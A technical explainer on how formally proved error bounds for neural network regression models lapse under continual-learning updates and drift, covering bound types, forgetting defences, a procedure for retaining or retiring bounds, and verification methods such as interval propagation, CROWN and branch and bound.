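# Keeping formal error bounds on a neural network regression model as it is updated

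## Why a proved error bound lapses when the model is updated

A regression network is a neural network that predicts one or more numbers, unlike a classifier, which predicts a label. It passes inputs such as temperature, hour of the day, and yesterday's electricity demand through layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The last layer outputs the prediction. The network's layout normally stays the same, so the weights (including the constants) determine what it computes.

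Training sets the network's weights. An engineer runs the network on examples with known answers and computes its error, called the loss $L$, usually as the average squared difference between prediction and truth. The training algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\partial L/\partial w$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and $\eta$ is the step size. After many such steps, the network is deployed.

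A regression model rarely stays unchanged. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, for example, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) predicted hourly electricity demand four days ahead. Their datasets included the grid of the German state of Baden-Württemberg and 200 local feeder lines there. They trained new models every month because people install new appliances and change their habits, and on both of these datasets the monthly models beat models trained once a year.

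Hertel and colleagues could train on all past data each time. Many operators can't, because of storage limits, privacy rules or the need for uninterrupted service. They turn to continual learning, which means training one model further on data that arrive over time, usually without access to all the old data. The problem is that training on later data raises the error on earlier data, which is called forgetting. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that training on new data moves the weights toward values that suit the new data, and so probably away from those that suited the old. The many small changes do not mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks, although researchers in the 1980s hoped they would. The same network can learn both tasks if the training mixes them, so forgetting does not happen simply because the network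 is too small.

A regression network can forget earlier data when it is trained on new data. In *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems*, Samuel and Ahmed (2025) trained a network to predict the air drag of car designs, feeding it four batches of cars in order of rising drag. When tested on all four batches afterwards, the final network predicted only drag values from the range of the last two, even for low-drag cars.

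### Measured error and proved bound

To measure test error, someone runs the finished network on examples not used in training and averages the errors. The result describes those examples, but the average can hide large errors on some of them. In the load benchmark, for example, the pretrained forecaster Chronos-2 made large errors around holidays, and on the days before Christmas it predicted far more demand than there was.

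An error bound is a stated limit on the prediction error, together with the inputs or distribution it covers and the assumptions under which it holds. Proving one requires an argument about the network itself. For example, a network with a single weight $w$ might predict $wx$ for input $x$. Suppose the true answer is $x$ for every input from 0 to 1, and training has left $w = 1.05$. The error is $|w-1|\,x$, which is at most 0.05 on that range. So a limit of 0.1 holds for every input from 0 to 1, including untested ones.

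A certificate is a checkable record proving that a given network satisfies a given bound. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, define theirs as a chain of constraints, one per layer. If the values entering a layer satisfy its constraint, the values leaving it must satisfy the next one, and the last constraint implies the property the user wanted. In their example, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the last constraint keeps one of the five outputs between 2.0411 and 2.3862 for every input in a stated region. Anyone can check the chain layer by layer without repeating the work of finding it.

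A proof method is sound if it never declares a false bound proved, but a sound method may still fail to prove a true one. Many fast methods track a range of possible values for each neuron, and these ranges come out too wide. For example, if two neurons always carry the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is exactly 0, but arithmetic on the two ranges alone allows anything from −1 to 1. Exact methods avoid this problem but, as Pham and Sun note, often can't handle larger networks. So when a fast method fails to prove the old bound for the updated weights, the bound may or may not still hold.

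### What an update undoes

The one-weight network now gets a new training example from outside the old range, with input 2 and true answer 2.6. The squared error is $(2w-2.6)^2$, its slope at $w = 1.05$ is −2, and one training step of size 0.05 moves the weight to 1.15. The network now fits the new example better, but its error at input 1 has grown to 0.15. The bound is therefore false, although the old inputs and their true answers have not changed. With a smaller step, the weight might have stopped at 1.08, and the bound would still have held. The old proof would not have shown this, because it applied only to the weight 1.05. A lapsed bound may therefore still be true, but nobody has proved it for the weights now in use.

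Pham and Sun measured how often proved properties of classifiers still hold after ordinary retraining. Of 42 collision-avoidance networks, each with one proved property, 37 still had it after retraining on new situations. A network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9 kept none of its 25 proved properties, and a network for small colour photographs also lost all 25 of its properties. An income classifier kept all ten. Pham and Sun conjecture that the outcome depends mainly on how much the new data differ from the old, which fits these four cases, but four is a small sample.

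A guarantee can also fail when the data change, even if the weights don't. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) defines a safe update as one that keeps the expected value of some score, such as the error rate, below a limit, whatever new data the update used. That expected value is calculated over one fixed distribution of inputs and answers. If the grid starts to produce different data, the theorem remains correct but no longer applies to the grid. Bounds that hold for every input in a region don't depend on a distribution, but they still assume that the true answers don't change, and they don't cover inputs outside the region.

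Real power data suggest how large the effect can be. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (He, Uhrweiller and Sick, 2026) studied 95 generators, consumers and groups of consumers on a regional grid. A model trained on nearly two years of data had an average error, as a fraction of each unit's capacity, of 0.041 on validation data and 0.142 over the following 31 days, with no update in between. The paper attributes the increase to drift in the relation between weather and power. The exact size of the increase deserves some caution, because one month is a short window and covers only one season. Models are usually updated because of drift, so the data and the weights tend to change together.

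Continual updating also uses up the examples that a sample-based guarantee depends on. Such a guarantee includes an allowance for sampling error, which is valid only if the examples are independent of the model being tested. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore require independent draws that were not used in training. In the monthly load schedule, the latest month serves as validation data, which decides when training stops, and all earlier months serve as training data. A month later, the former validation month becomes training data. This does no harm in the benchmark, which takes its test errors from later months, but an operator who had calculated a guarantee from March's examples could not reuse them for a model that had since trained on March.

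Keeping a test set out of training doesn't fully solve this, because people also use test sets to choose between versions of a model. Suppose twenty candidate versions all have the same true error. Their measured errors will differ by chance, so the version with the lowest measured error is no better than the rest, and its measured error will usually be lower than its true error. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes how this problem can also develop gradually. A developer who proposes one change after another, and learns each time whether it passed, can unintentionally fit the model to chance patterns in the test set. The US Food and Drug Administration has shown interest in letting makers of medical devices update their software, but in medicine it is often impossible to collect a fresh test set for every update.

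### Why the usual defences prove no limit

Forgetting causes much of this, so preventing it might preserve the bound. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) sorts continual learning methods for preventing forgetting into three groups. Replay methods bring back old examples, regularisation methods penalise changes to important weights, and architecture methods give new tasks their own parts of the network.

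The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. Training on the new data minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ estimates how much performance on the old data depends on it, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Movement away from the old weights costs something, and more for weights that matter more. No amount of movement is forbidden.

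In the one-weight network, adding a penalty of $16(w-1.05)^2$ to the squared error on the new example makes the best weight exactly 1.10, just inside the limit, so the bound holds. If the true answer for input 2 is 3.6 instead of 2.6, the same penalty gives a best weight of 1.20, and the bound breaks. A stronger penalty could prevent this, but for any strength fixed in advance, there is a new example whose true answer is far enough from the network's prediction to break the bound.

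Replay adds the loss on some old examples to the loss on the new ones. The old examples are usually stored, though a second network can generate imitations instead. Either way, training keeps the average loss on the replayed examples low, which does not usefully bound the error at any other input. Replay can even increase forgetting, as *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows for linear regression models trained on a sequence of tasks. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that, at certain signal-to-noise ratios, some forgetting can remain even when all past data is stored.

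These methods vary a good deal in how well they work in practice, including on regression. On Samuel and Ahmed's car-drag data, a network with no protection against forgetting ended with an average error of 9.33%. EWC reduced this only to 9.24%. Replay, which stored at most a fifth of the data, reduced it to 2.07%, close to the 1.57% from retraining on everything.

Results were less encouraging for the power forecasts of He and colleagues. After all updates, the error on the first 104 days of data had on average roughly tripled under a version of EWC and doubled under replay of randomly chosen old examples. With generated examples it rose by about a third on average, but the spread across the 95 units was wider than that rise, so some did much worse. Yet EWC forecast the final month better than random replay did, with an error of 0.140 against 0.159. Some forgetting helps if conditions really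 have changed, which may suit an operator who cares only about next month, but it is a problem for one who has promised a bound under last year's conditions.

Better average performance also does not guarantee that proved properties still hold. When Pham and Sun replayed a fifth of the old data, accuracy on the colour photographs rose from 37.0% to 46.8%, but only 4 of the 25 proved properties still held. For the digit network, 23 of 25 held, and for the other two groups, all of them did. The method offered no way to predict which result to expect. For this reason, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues hold that models updated with such defences still need to be rechecked after every update.

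The bound survives in one case, when each task has its own network and nobody changes that network again. Its weights then stay identical to those in the certificate, and so do its outputs. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that this arrangement causes no forgetting at all. Designs that share parts between tasks can also keep the old outputs unchanged if nothing trained later feeds into the old part. Freezing only the weights that seem important doesn't guarantee this, because the remaining weights can still alter the old outputs.

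Keeping a separate part for each task works only if someone knows which part to use. This is easy for a utility with one network per feeder line, because the meter identifies the line. It is much harder when the tasks are conditions without clear boundaries between them. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) gives the example of a car that learns to drive in snow and must not lose the skill over the summer, and describes the need to know the task at the time of use as a major practical drawback. On a slushy road in October, choosing between the winter and summer networks is itself a prediction that can be wrong. Separate parts also don't correct for drift, because a frozen network keeps giving its old outputs after the true answers have changed.

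Few researchers have tried to preserve a proof through an update, and most of their work concerns classifiers. In 2021, He and Sick wrote in *CLeaR* that they knew of no research on forgetting in regression tasks. In 2024, Pham and Sun called the preservation of verified properties an unexplored topic, and they went on to build a retraining method around certificates. The "regression" in their title appears to be the software engineering term for something that worked before an update and fails after it; their tests concern predicted labels. The definitions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for numerical outputs, but their experiments also use classifiers.

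A classifier computes a number for each label and picks the largest. The certificates of Pham and Sun are limits on those numbers, so the same methods can bound the output of a regression network. The survival counts don't transfer to regression, because a correct label survives any shift that leaves its number the largest, while a bound on a predicted quantity is only sure to hold if the output moves by no more than the bound's margin. Regression bounds may well break more easily than the classifier results suggest, but those experiments did not test this.

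## Stating the bound that is to be kept

Regression networks have four common kinds of bound: a range for the output, a maximum error against a known reference, a mean loss, and the coverage of a prediction interval. These bounds rest on different assumptions, so different events invalidate them. Let $f$ be the network with its current weights, $g$ the function that gives the true answers, and $X$ a region of inputs.

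### Output ranges

The simplest bound limits what the network can output:

$$l \le f(x) \le u \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

It assumes nothing about the world, so an update can break it by changing $f$, but a change in the data can't.

For the same reason, it puts no limit on the error. Pham and Sun's collision-avoidance certificate keeps an output between about 2.04 and 2.39. If the right value were 2.2 throughout the region, the error would be at most 0.19. If it were 5, every prediction there would be wrong by more than 2.6, and the certificate would still be valid. Robustness proofs, which show that the output stays stable when the input moves slightly, don't limit the error either. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that a stable output can still be wrong, because the only known right answer in such a proof is the label somebody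 gave the central point.

An error bound therefore also needs a range for the true value. If the true value lies between $a$ and $b$ and the output lies between $l$ and $u$, the error is at most the larger of $u-a$ and $b-l$. If the true value were between 2.1 and 2.3, the collision-avoidance output would be wrong by at most 0.29.

### A largest error against a known reference

When somebody knows $g$, the bound can compare the two functions directly:

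$$|f(x)-g(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for networks that replace the equations of motion of a physical system. An engineer can then treat the error as an unknown disturbance no larger than $\varepsilon$. Any safety property that holds for the network under every such disturbance also holds for the original equations. The method needs linear functions that enclose $g$ from above and below on each small box of inputs, but it doesn't need an exact formula for $g$.

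Those enclosures remain usable after an update changes $f$, but not after the system being modelled changes, even if $f$ stays the same. For example, if a machine's joints wear and its friction rises, the inequality still holds for the equations, but the equations no longer describe the machine.

Sometimes $g$ is known only through an equation it satisfies. In *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025) bound a network's distance from the unknown true solution of a partial differential equation. They compute upper limits on the size of networks and their derivatives, and combine these with estimates for the particular equation. The check works however the network was trained, so an engineer could rerun it after an update. The paper measures distance in a norm suited to the equation, which may not be the largest error at any point, so any statement of such a bound has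 to include the norm.

*Learn and Verify* (2026) bounds the solution of an ordinary differential equation between a lower and an upper function. For the logistic equation, which describes growth that levels off, the checks succeeded at a tolerance of about 0.008 and failed at about 0.004. The paper treats this threshold as a rough estimate of the network's real error, which may be too high.

### Specifying how inputs arise

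Most regression problems have no formula for the right answer. For example, people train networks to estimate a camera's position from a photograph because nobody can write down the function from pixels to position. Yang and Rinard instead specify the possible states of the world and the process by which each state produces an input. Each state includes the right answer for the input it produces.

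The test case is a simulated road with a centreline and two side lines. The camera can sit up to 40 length units to either side of the centreline and turn up to 60° each way, and the network estimates its offset and angle from an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The method divides this space of positions into small tiles. For example, one tile might cover offsets from 10.0 to 10.1. The camera's geometry gives the darkest and brightest value each pixel can take anywhere in the tile, and a solver finds the lowest and highest offset the network can output for any image within those pixel limits. If the outputs run from 9.8 to 10.4, the error in this tile is at most 0.4, because the true offset is between 10.0 and 10.1. The largest error bound over all tiles holds for every image the camera can take.

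With 960,000 tiles and four optimisation problems per tile, the solver ran for about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units and the angle error never exceeds 7.13°. Errors of 9.12 units and 4.08° occurred at sampled positions, so the network's real errors account for much of the bound. At roughly 5 centimetres per unit, 12.66 units is 63 centimetres, which seems too much for steering within a lane 2.5 metres wide. But at 99% of positions, the proved limit was below 2.65 units, or 13 centimetres. A bound that varies by region is therefore much more useful here than a single global one.

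After the network is updated, the tiles, the true ranges and the pixel limits remain valid because none of them depends on the network. The output ranges, which took most of the computing time, are no longer guaranteed. If a road crew repaints the lines instead, the output ranges remain correct for the old pixel limits, but real images may now fall outside those limits.

Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit problems where a few numbers describe the state and the observation process can be modelled precisely. The road they model has no traffic, rain or shadows. It is easy to check whether an image falls within the pixel limits of some tile, but they know of no practical way to tell whether the specified camera could have taken it. Electricity demand has no comparable model linking every household's state to a forecaster's inputs, so the method cannot be used for the load forecasts described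 earlier.

### From sampled points to a whole region

A weaker kind of knowledge about $g$ can be enough. Suppose that the error is at most $e$ at a set of sampled inputs, and that every input in $X$ lies within distance $r$ of a sample. Suppose also that the network changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of input and the reference by at most $L_g$. These limits on steepness are called Lipschitz constants. For any input $x$, take a sample $s$ within distance $r$. Then

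$$|f(x)-g(x)| \le |f(x)-f(s)| + |f(s)-g(s)| + |g(s)-g(x)| \le e + (L_f+L_g)\,r.$$

If the sampled error is 0.10, both constants are 1 and the distance is 0.05, the error is at most $0.10 + (1+1)\times 0.05 = 0.20$ everywhere in the region.

The weights determine $L_f$, so software can bound it. $L_g$ is an assumption about the world, and no finite set of samples can confirm it, because $g$ might have a spike between two of them. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) instead estimates the steepness of the difference $f-g$ from data, which can give a much smaller number but makes the guarantee probabilistic. For example, if the network and the reference both rise with a slope of exactly 1, their difference is constant and the error is at most 0.10 everywhere.

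The steepness term is often the largest part of the bound. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2024) compared ordinary networks with networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant. On a simulated two-jointed robot arm, both had a mean squared test error of 0.00268, or a typical error of about 0.05. The bounds were 4.11 for the ordinary networks and 0.83 for the constrained ones. The covering argument also needs many samples. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and $r$ is 0.05 in every direction, one input needs 10 samples and six inputs need a million.

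An update can break this bound without changing the error at any sample. If training leaves $e$ at 0.10 but raises $L_f$ from 1 to 3, the guaranteed limit rises to 0.30. The operator therefore has to recompute both $e$ and $L_f$, and recomputing $e$ requires the old samples, which may no longer exist.

Wei and colleagues prove that if noise can make a label differ from the true value by up to $c$, the bound grows by $c$, so with $c = 0.03$ the bound in the example becomes 0.23. Noise with no upper limit, such as normally distributed noise, has no such $c$, so the argument gives no bound. In their calculations they treat the labels as the truth, because in practice nobody knows the true function exactly. Their labels came from filtering and differentiating noisy position measurements, so strictly speaking the figures of 4.11 and 0.83 bound the error only if those labels were exact.

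Two evenings with identical inputs can have different electricity demand, so the bound must specify whether it covers the next outcome or the average outcome for those inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that with continuous inputs and no assumptions about the distribution, a guaranteed interval for the average must be at least as wide as one for the outcome. A narrower interval for the average requires an extra assumption, such as a limit on how steeply the average can change with the inputs.

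### Mean loss, and what clipping hides

A bound on the mean loss tolerates some large errors as long as they are rare enough:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] \le \delta,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $P$ is a fixed distribution of inputs and answers. An update can break it by changing $f$, and drift makes it irrelevant by replacing $P$. Nobody knows $P$, so an operator has to estimate the mean from examples.

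Squared error is a problem here because it has no upper limit. Suppose a network predicts 1,000 test cases perfectly, but a condition that occurs once in 10,000 cases produces a squared error of one million. A test of 1,000 cases would miss that condition about nine times in ten, though the true mean is 100. If the rare error were a billion, the mean would be 100,000 and the test results would look the same. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof of this form. The general result goes back to Bahadur and Savage in 1956. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version for quantities with no limit in either direction, in which any interval guaranteed to capture the mean for every distribution has infinite expected length.

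The usual remedy is to clip the loss, replacing $\ell$ with $\min(\ell, U)$ for a chosen ceiling $U$. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict their strict guarantees to scores that are already bounded or have been clipped, but they did not test a clipped regression loss. For unbounded scores they also offer a normal approximation, which is only approximately correct in large samples and gives no guarantee for a finite sample. The other remedy requires a known bound on the variance or a similar quantity. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) uses this approach and stresses that the bound must be known beforehand.

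A clipped mean doesn't show how large the worst errors are. Suppose 999 cases in 1,000 have a squared error of 1 and the last has a squared error of 10,000. The true mean is about 11, but if squared errors are clipped at 100, the clipped mean is about 1.1. If an update makes the rare squared error a hundred times larger, the true mean rises to about 1,001 but the clipped mean stays the same, so a certificate on the clipped mean would still hold. The certificate would still limit how often large errors occur, because a clipped mean of at most 1.1 implies that no more than 1.1% of cases have a squared error of 100 or above.

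Physical limits can make clipping the loss unnecessary. A generator's output lies between zero and its capacity. If the operator also forces every forecast into that range, the squared error divided by the capacity squared can't exceed 1. Forcing a forecast into range never increases the real error and may reduce it, whereas clipping the loss limits only the recorded error.

### Coverage of a prediction interval

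Here the network comes with an interval $C(x)$ around each prediction, and the bound is

$$\Pr\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The standard way to get such intervals is conformal prediction, which sets their width from errors on other examples. Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, explain that the guarantee requires exchangeable data and a procedure that treats all examples symmetrically, but does not require the model to be accurate. If an update makes the network worse, the operator can still maintain coverage by recalculating the widths properly, which makes the intervals wider. Coverage can fail if the operator keeps the old widths with the new weights. It can also fail if the data drift, because old and new data are then no longer exchangeable. A useful statement of this bound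 should also limit the width, since an interval wide enough to contain every possible outcome has perfect coverage.

The probability is an average over all cases, and the user may care about only some of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage can drop below $1-\alpha$ among cases chosen for their high predictions. This could happen to a grid operator who uses the intervals only when the forecast shows a peak. The guarantee also does not extend to a whole batch. With 24 independent test cases and plenty of calibration data, the chance that every 95% interval contains its outcome is only about 29%. Coverage also does not limit how far an outcome can fall outside its interval.

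### When the old bound describes an old truth

Keeping an old bound may force the network to stay wrong if the true answers have changed, a case this report has not yet considered. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of change. In virtual drift, inputs arrive from new or previously rare regions, and the old answers remain right. In real drift, the same input has a new right answer, and a model should not try to preserve both the old answer and the new one. The paper is about classifiers, but the distinction applies directly to regression, since $g$ either has or hasn't changed on the old region.

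In regression, a true value can shift by any amount, and whether a model can satisfy both the old and new bounds depends on the size of the shift. If the old and new truths differ at some input by more than the sum of the two tolerances, no model can satisfy both. In the one-weight network example, the true answer is $x$ on inputs from 0 to 1, and each bound has a tolerance of 0.1. If the truth becomes $1.3x$, the two truths differ by 0.3 at input 1, which exceeds the combined tolerance of 0.2, so one bound has to be given up. If it becomes $1.15x$, any weight from 1.05 to 1.10 satisfies both.

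Bounds can also conflict when the true answers haven't changed. The earlier example with input 2 and true answer 2.6 needs a weight of at least 1.25 for an error of at most 0.1, but the old bound allows at most 1.10. The two requirements concern different inputs, so a larger network could meet both. More generally, *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) states that learning without forgetting is infeasible unless one set of weights minimises the loss on every task. Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026), in *PMF-CL*, hold that real tasks rarely share such a set. They look for weights at which no task's loss can fall without another's rising. This is a sensible way to divide unavoidable losses, but it doesn't keep any of them below a promised limit.

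Meeting error bounds on several tasks requires only that their sets of acceptable weights overlap, which is a weaker condition than sharing a minimum. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a certified set of weights for each task and take the intersection, and their basic procedure stops if the intersection is empty. But a certified set contains only the weights for which the proof succeeded, so the intersection can be empty because the proof is loose, the network is too small, or the true function has changed. Only a change in the true function is a reason to give up the old bound.

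### Retain, revise or retire

The decision should therefore rest on fresh evidence about the true answers. If an operator retires whichever bounds the updated model fails, the bounds never constrain an update. A workable procedure is:

1. Before the update, record each bound's region or distribution, its reference, its tolerance and its purpose, together with the evidence that would justify changing it.
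2. Collect new labelled examples from the old region and compare them with the old reference, not with the network. A rise in the network's error doesn't settle the matter. Cossu and colleagues describe a "zoom-in" drift, in which inputs concentrate where the old data were sparse and the model was never accurate.
3. If the new answers match the old reference to within the label noise, retain the bound. An update that breaks it is then a bad update.
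4. If they don't match, find out where. The affected part of the input space is the drift's influence zone, and the bound can stay in force outside it.
5. Inside the zone, revise the bound. If the new truth differs from the old by at most $d$, a network proved to be within $\varepsilon$ of the old truth is within $\varepsilon + d$ of the new one. A bound of 0.20 and a shift of 0.05 give 0.25 with no new proof about the network. The covering argument can supply $d$ from sampled differences, given limits on the steepness of both truths. If the result is too loose to be useful, the operator needs a new reference and a new proof.
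6. Retire the old bound where its reference is wrong by more than its users can accept. Keep the old network and certificate on file, because old conditions sometimes return.

Suppose households on a feeder line install solar panels. Demand from the grid falls at midday in sunny weather and stays the same at night. The operator would keep the night-time bound and revise or drop the midday one. A limit that keeps forecasts below the cable's capacity is an output range, and it would not need to change. The operator could also add installed solar capacity as an input to the model. Days before and after the installation would then be different inputs, so the old and new answers could both be correct.

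Medical device makers already do something like the first step. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises final guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in August 2025. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to its AI software, then make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

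Once a bound is retired, stored examples from the influence zone have wrong target values, and replaying them would pull the network back toward the old values. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) addresses this problem in classifiers, where changes to known classes make stored samples outdated. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) goes further and removes the influence of outdated data from the trained network, as a less compute-intensive alternative to repeated retraining on recent data. Its experiments cover image classification with sudden drift. Neither paper tests a regression model with a proved bound.

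## Proving the bound for the first version

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region. Most verifiers do this by computing limits on the output, and if the verifier is sound, those limits always contain the true range.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show the main methods:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2.$$

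The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$ replaces negative values with zero. Up to $x=1$, the second neuron outputs zero and $f(x)=x$. Above $x=1$, $f(x)=x-0.5(x-1)=0.5x+0.5$. The output rises from 0 to 1 on the first piece and from 1 to 1.5 on the second, so its true range is [0, 1.5]. A network of useful size has far too many such pieces for anyone to work out its range this way.

### Interval bound propagation

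The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper values for every neuron, layer by layer. On the example it goes as follows:

1. The first neuron receives $x$, which lies in [0, 2], so it outputs a value in [0, 2].
2. The second neuron receives $x-1$, which lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU removes the negative part, so it outputs a value in [0, 1].
3. The network's output is the first value minus half the second. The lowest combination is $0-0.5$ and the highest is $2-0$, which gives [−0.5, 2].

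For a whole layer $y = Wv+b$ whose incoming values lie between $l$ and $u$, the same arithmetic gives

$$W\,\frac{l+u}{2} + b \;\pm\; |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2},$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights.

The result is sound, but it is 2.5 wide, while the true range is 1.5 wide. An output of −0.5 would need the first neuron to output 0, which happens only at $x=0$, and the second to output 1, which happens only at $x=2$. As with the two identical neurons earlier, intervals ignore the dependence between neurons. Under the definitions in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), the loss occurs when the network copies $x$, because interval analysis replaces the pair $(x,x)$ with every pair of values from the interval. Deep networks copy values at every layer, and the slack tends to build up.

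How much slack there is depends on the weights as well as on the function. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that any one-input function made of straight pieces that never changes direction has a network for which plain intervals are exact. Their construction, applied to the example, gives

$$\big[1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))\big] + \big[0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1))\big].$$

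This equals $f(x)$ everywhere on [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for the first bracket and [0, 0.5] for the second, so the sum lies in [0, 1.5], which is the exact range. Retraining could therefore make a bound harder or easier to prove while hardly changing the predictions.

Rewriting doesn't always work. No ReLU network that computes $|x|$ has exact interval bounds on every region, although some networks come as close as desired. Mirman and colleagues also prove that for any network classifying a certain set of three points on a line, there is a true robustness statement that intervals can't prove. Only the result about $|x|$ applies directly to regression, because it concerns a numerical output. Engineers can train a network to have tight intervals by including the interval bounds in the loss, but Baader and colleagues note that this greatly reduces accuracy in classifiers.

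### Linear upper and lower bounds

The lost dependence comes back if the verifier carries formulas in $x$ instead of pairs of numbers. CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, encloses each neuron between two straight lines. It needs an interval $[l,u]$ for the value entering the neuron. If $l \ge 0$, ReLU changes nothing, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs zero, so in both cases a single line is exact. A neuron whose interval contains zero in its interior is unstable, and for it

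$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

CROWN then works backward from the output. To bound the output from above, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. Repeating this layer by layer leaves one linear function of the inputs. Its maximum over a box is easy to find, because it occurs where each input is at whichever end of its range makes the function larger.

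In the example, only the second neuron is unstable, with $z=x-1$, $l=-1$ and $u=1$. Its upper line is $x/2$, so

$$f(x) \ge x - 0.5\cdot\frac{x}{2} = 0.75x \ge 0.$$

Its lower line is $\lambda(x-1)$, so $f(x) \le x - 0.5\lambda(x-1)$. This upper bound is largest at $x=2$, where it equals $2-0.5\lambda$. With $\lambda=0$ the proved range is [0, 2]. With $\lambda=1$ it is [0, 1.5], which is the exact range, obtained without splitting. The tightness of the bound therefore depends on the slopes, which α,β-CROWN, a verifier that grew out of this work, tunes by gradient ascent.

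DeepPoly, another widely used method, is mathematically identical to CROWN. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Enclosing each ReLU between straight lines can also give loose bounds. The larger of two numbers is $\max(x,y) = y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, which lies in [0, 1] when both inputs do. Replacing the ReLU with its upper line gives $(x+y+1)/2$, which reaches 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for this function can be analyzed exactly on every box by a method that encloses neurons one at a time. Enclosing several neurons jointly gives tighter bounds, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that even enclosing every neuron in a layer together leaves some true properties of general ReLU networks unproved.

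### Splitting into cases

When the limits are too loose to prove a property, a verifier can divide the problem, a strategy called branch and bound. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) gives a simple version. The program takes the first region from a queue and computes its limits. If the limits satisfy the property, the program marks the region as proved. If they are inconclusive, it splits the region in two and puts both halves back in the queue. If it finds a violation, it stops. The property holds once the queue is empty. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

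Splitting the example at $x=1$ and using plain intervals gives [0, 1] on the left and [0.5, 2] on the right, which combine to [0, 2]. The lower end is now exact, but the upper end isn't, because the intervals are still computed as if the two neurons on the right varied independently, when both depend on the same $x$. Keeping the formula on each piece, $x$ on the left and $0.5x+0.5$ on the right, gives [0, 1] and [1, 1.5], which combine to the true range, [0, 1.5].

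A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating "on" ($z \ge 0$) and "off" ($z \le 0$) as separate cases. In the example, this gives the same cut at $x=1$. With two inputs, it can be much better than splitting the input region into boxes. For $\max(x,y)$, cutting the square into boxes of side $s$ still gives an upper limit of $1+s/2$ in the top corner, because the boundary between the cases runs diagonally through that box. Splitting on the neuron reduces the function to $x$ in one case and $y$ in the other, and both are at most 1.

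With $k$ unstable neurons there can be $2^k$ combinations of on and off. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by proving a whole branch at once whenever its limits are tight enough. If every neuron is a ReLU, splitting on neurons is complete, meaning that it can decide any property of this kind given unlimited time and exact arithmetic.

### From a range to an error bound

Suppose the reference for the example is $g(x)=0.75x$ and the tolerance is 0.3. The network and the reference both range over [0, 1.5], so comparing the two ranges proves only that the error is at most 1.5. As before, the bound is loose because the comparison ignores that both outputs depend on the same $x$.

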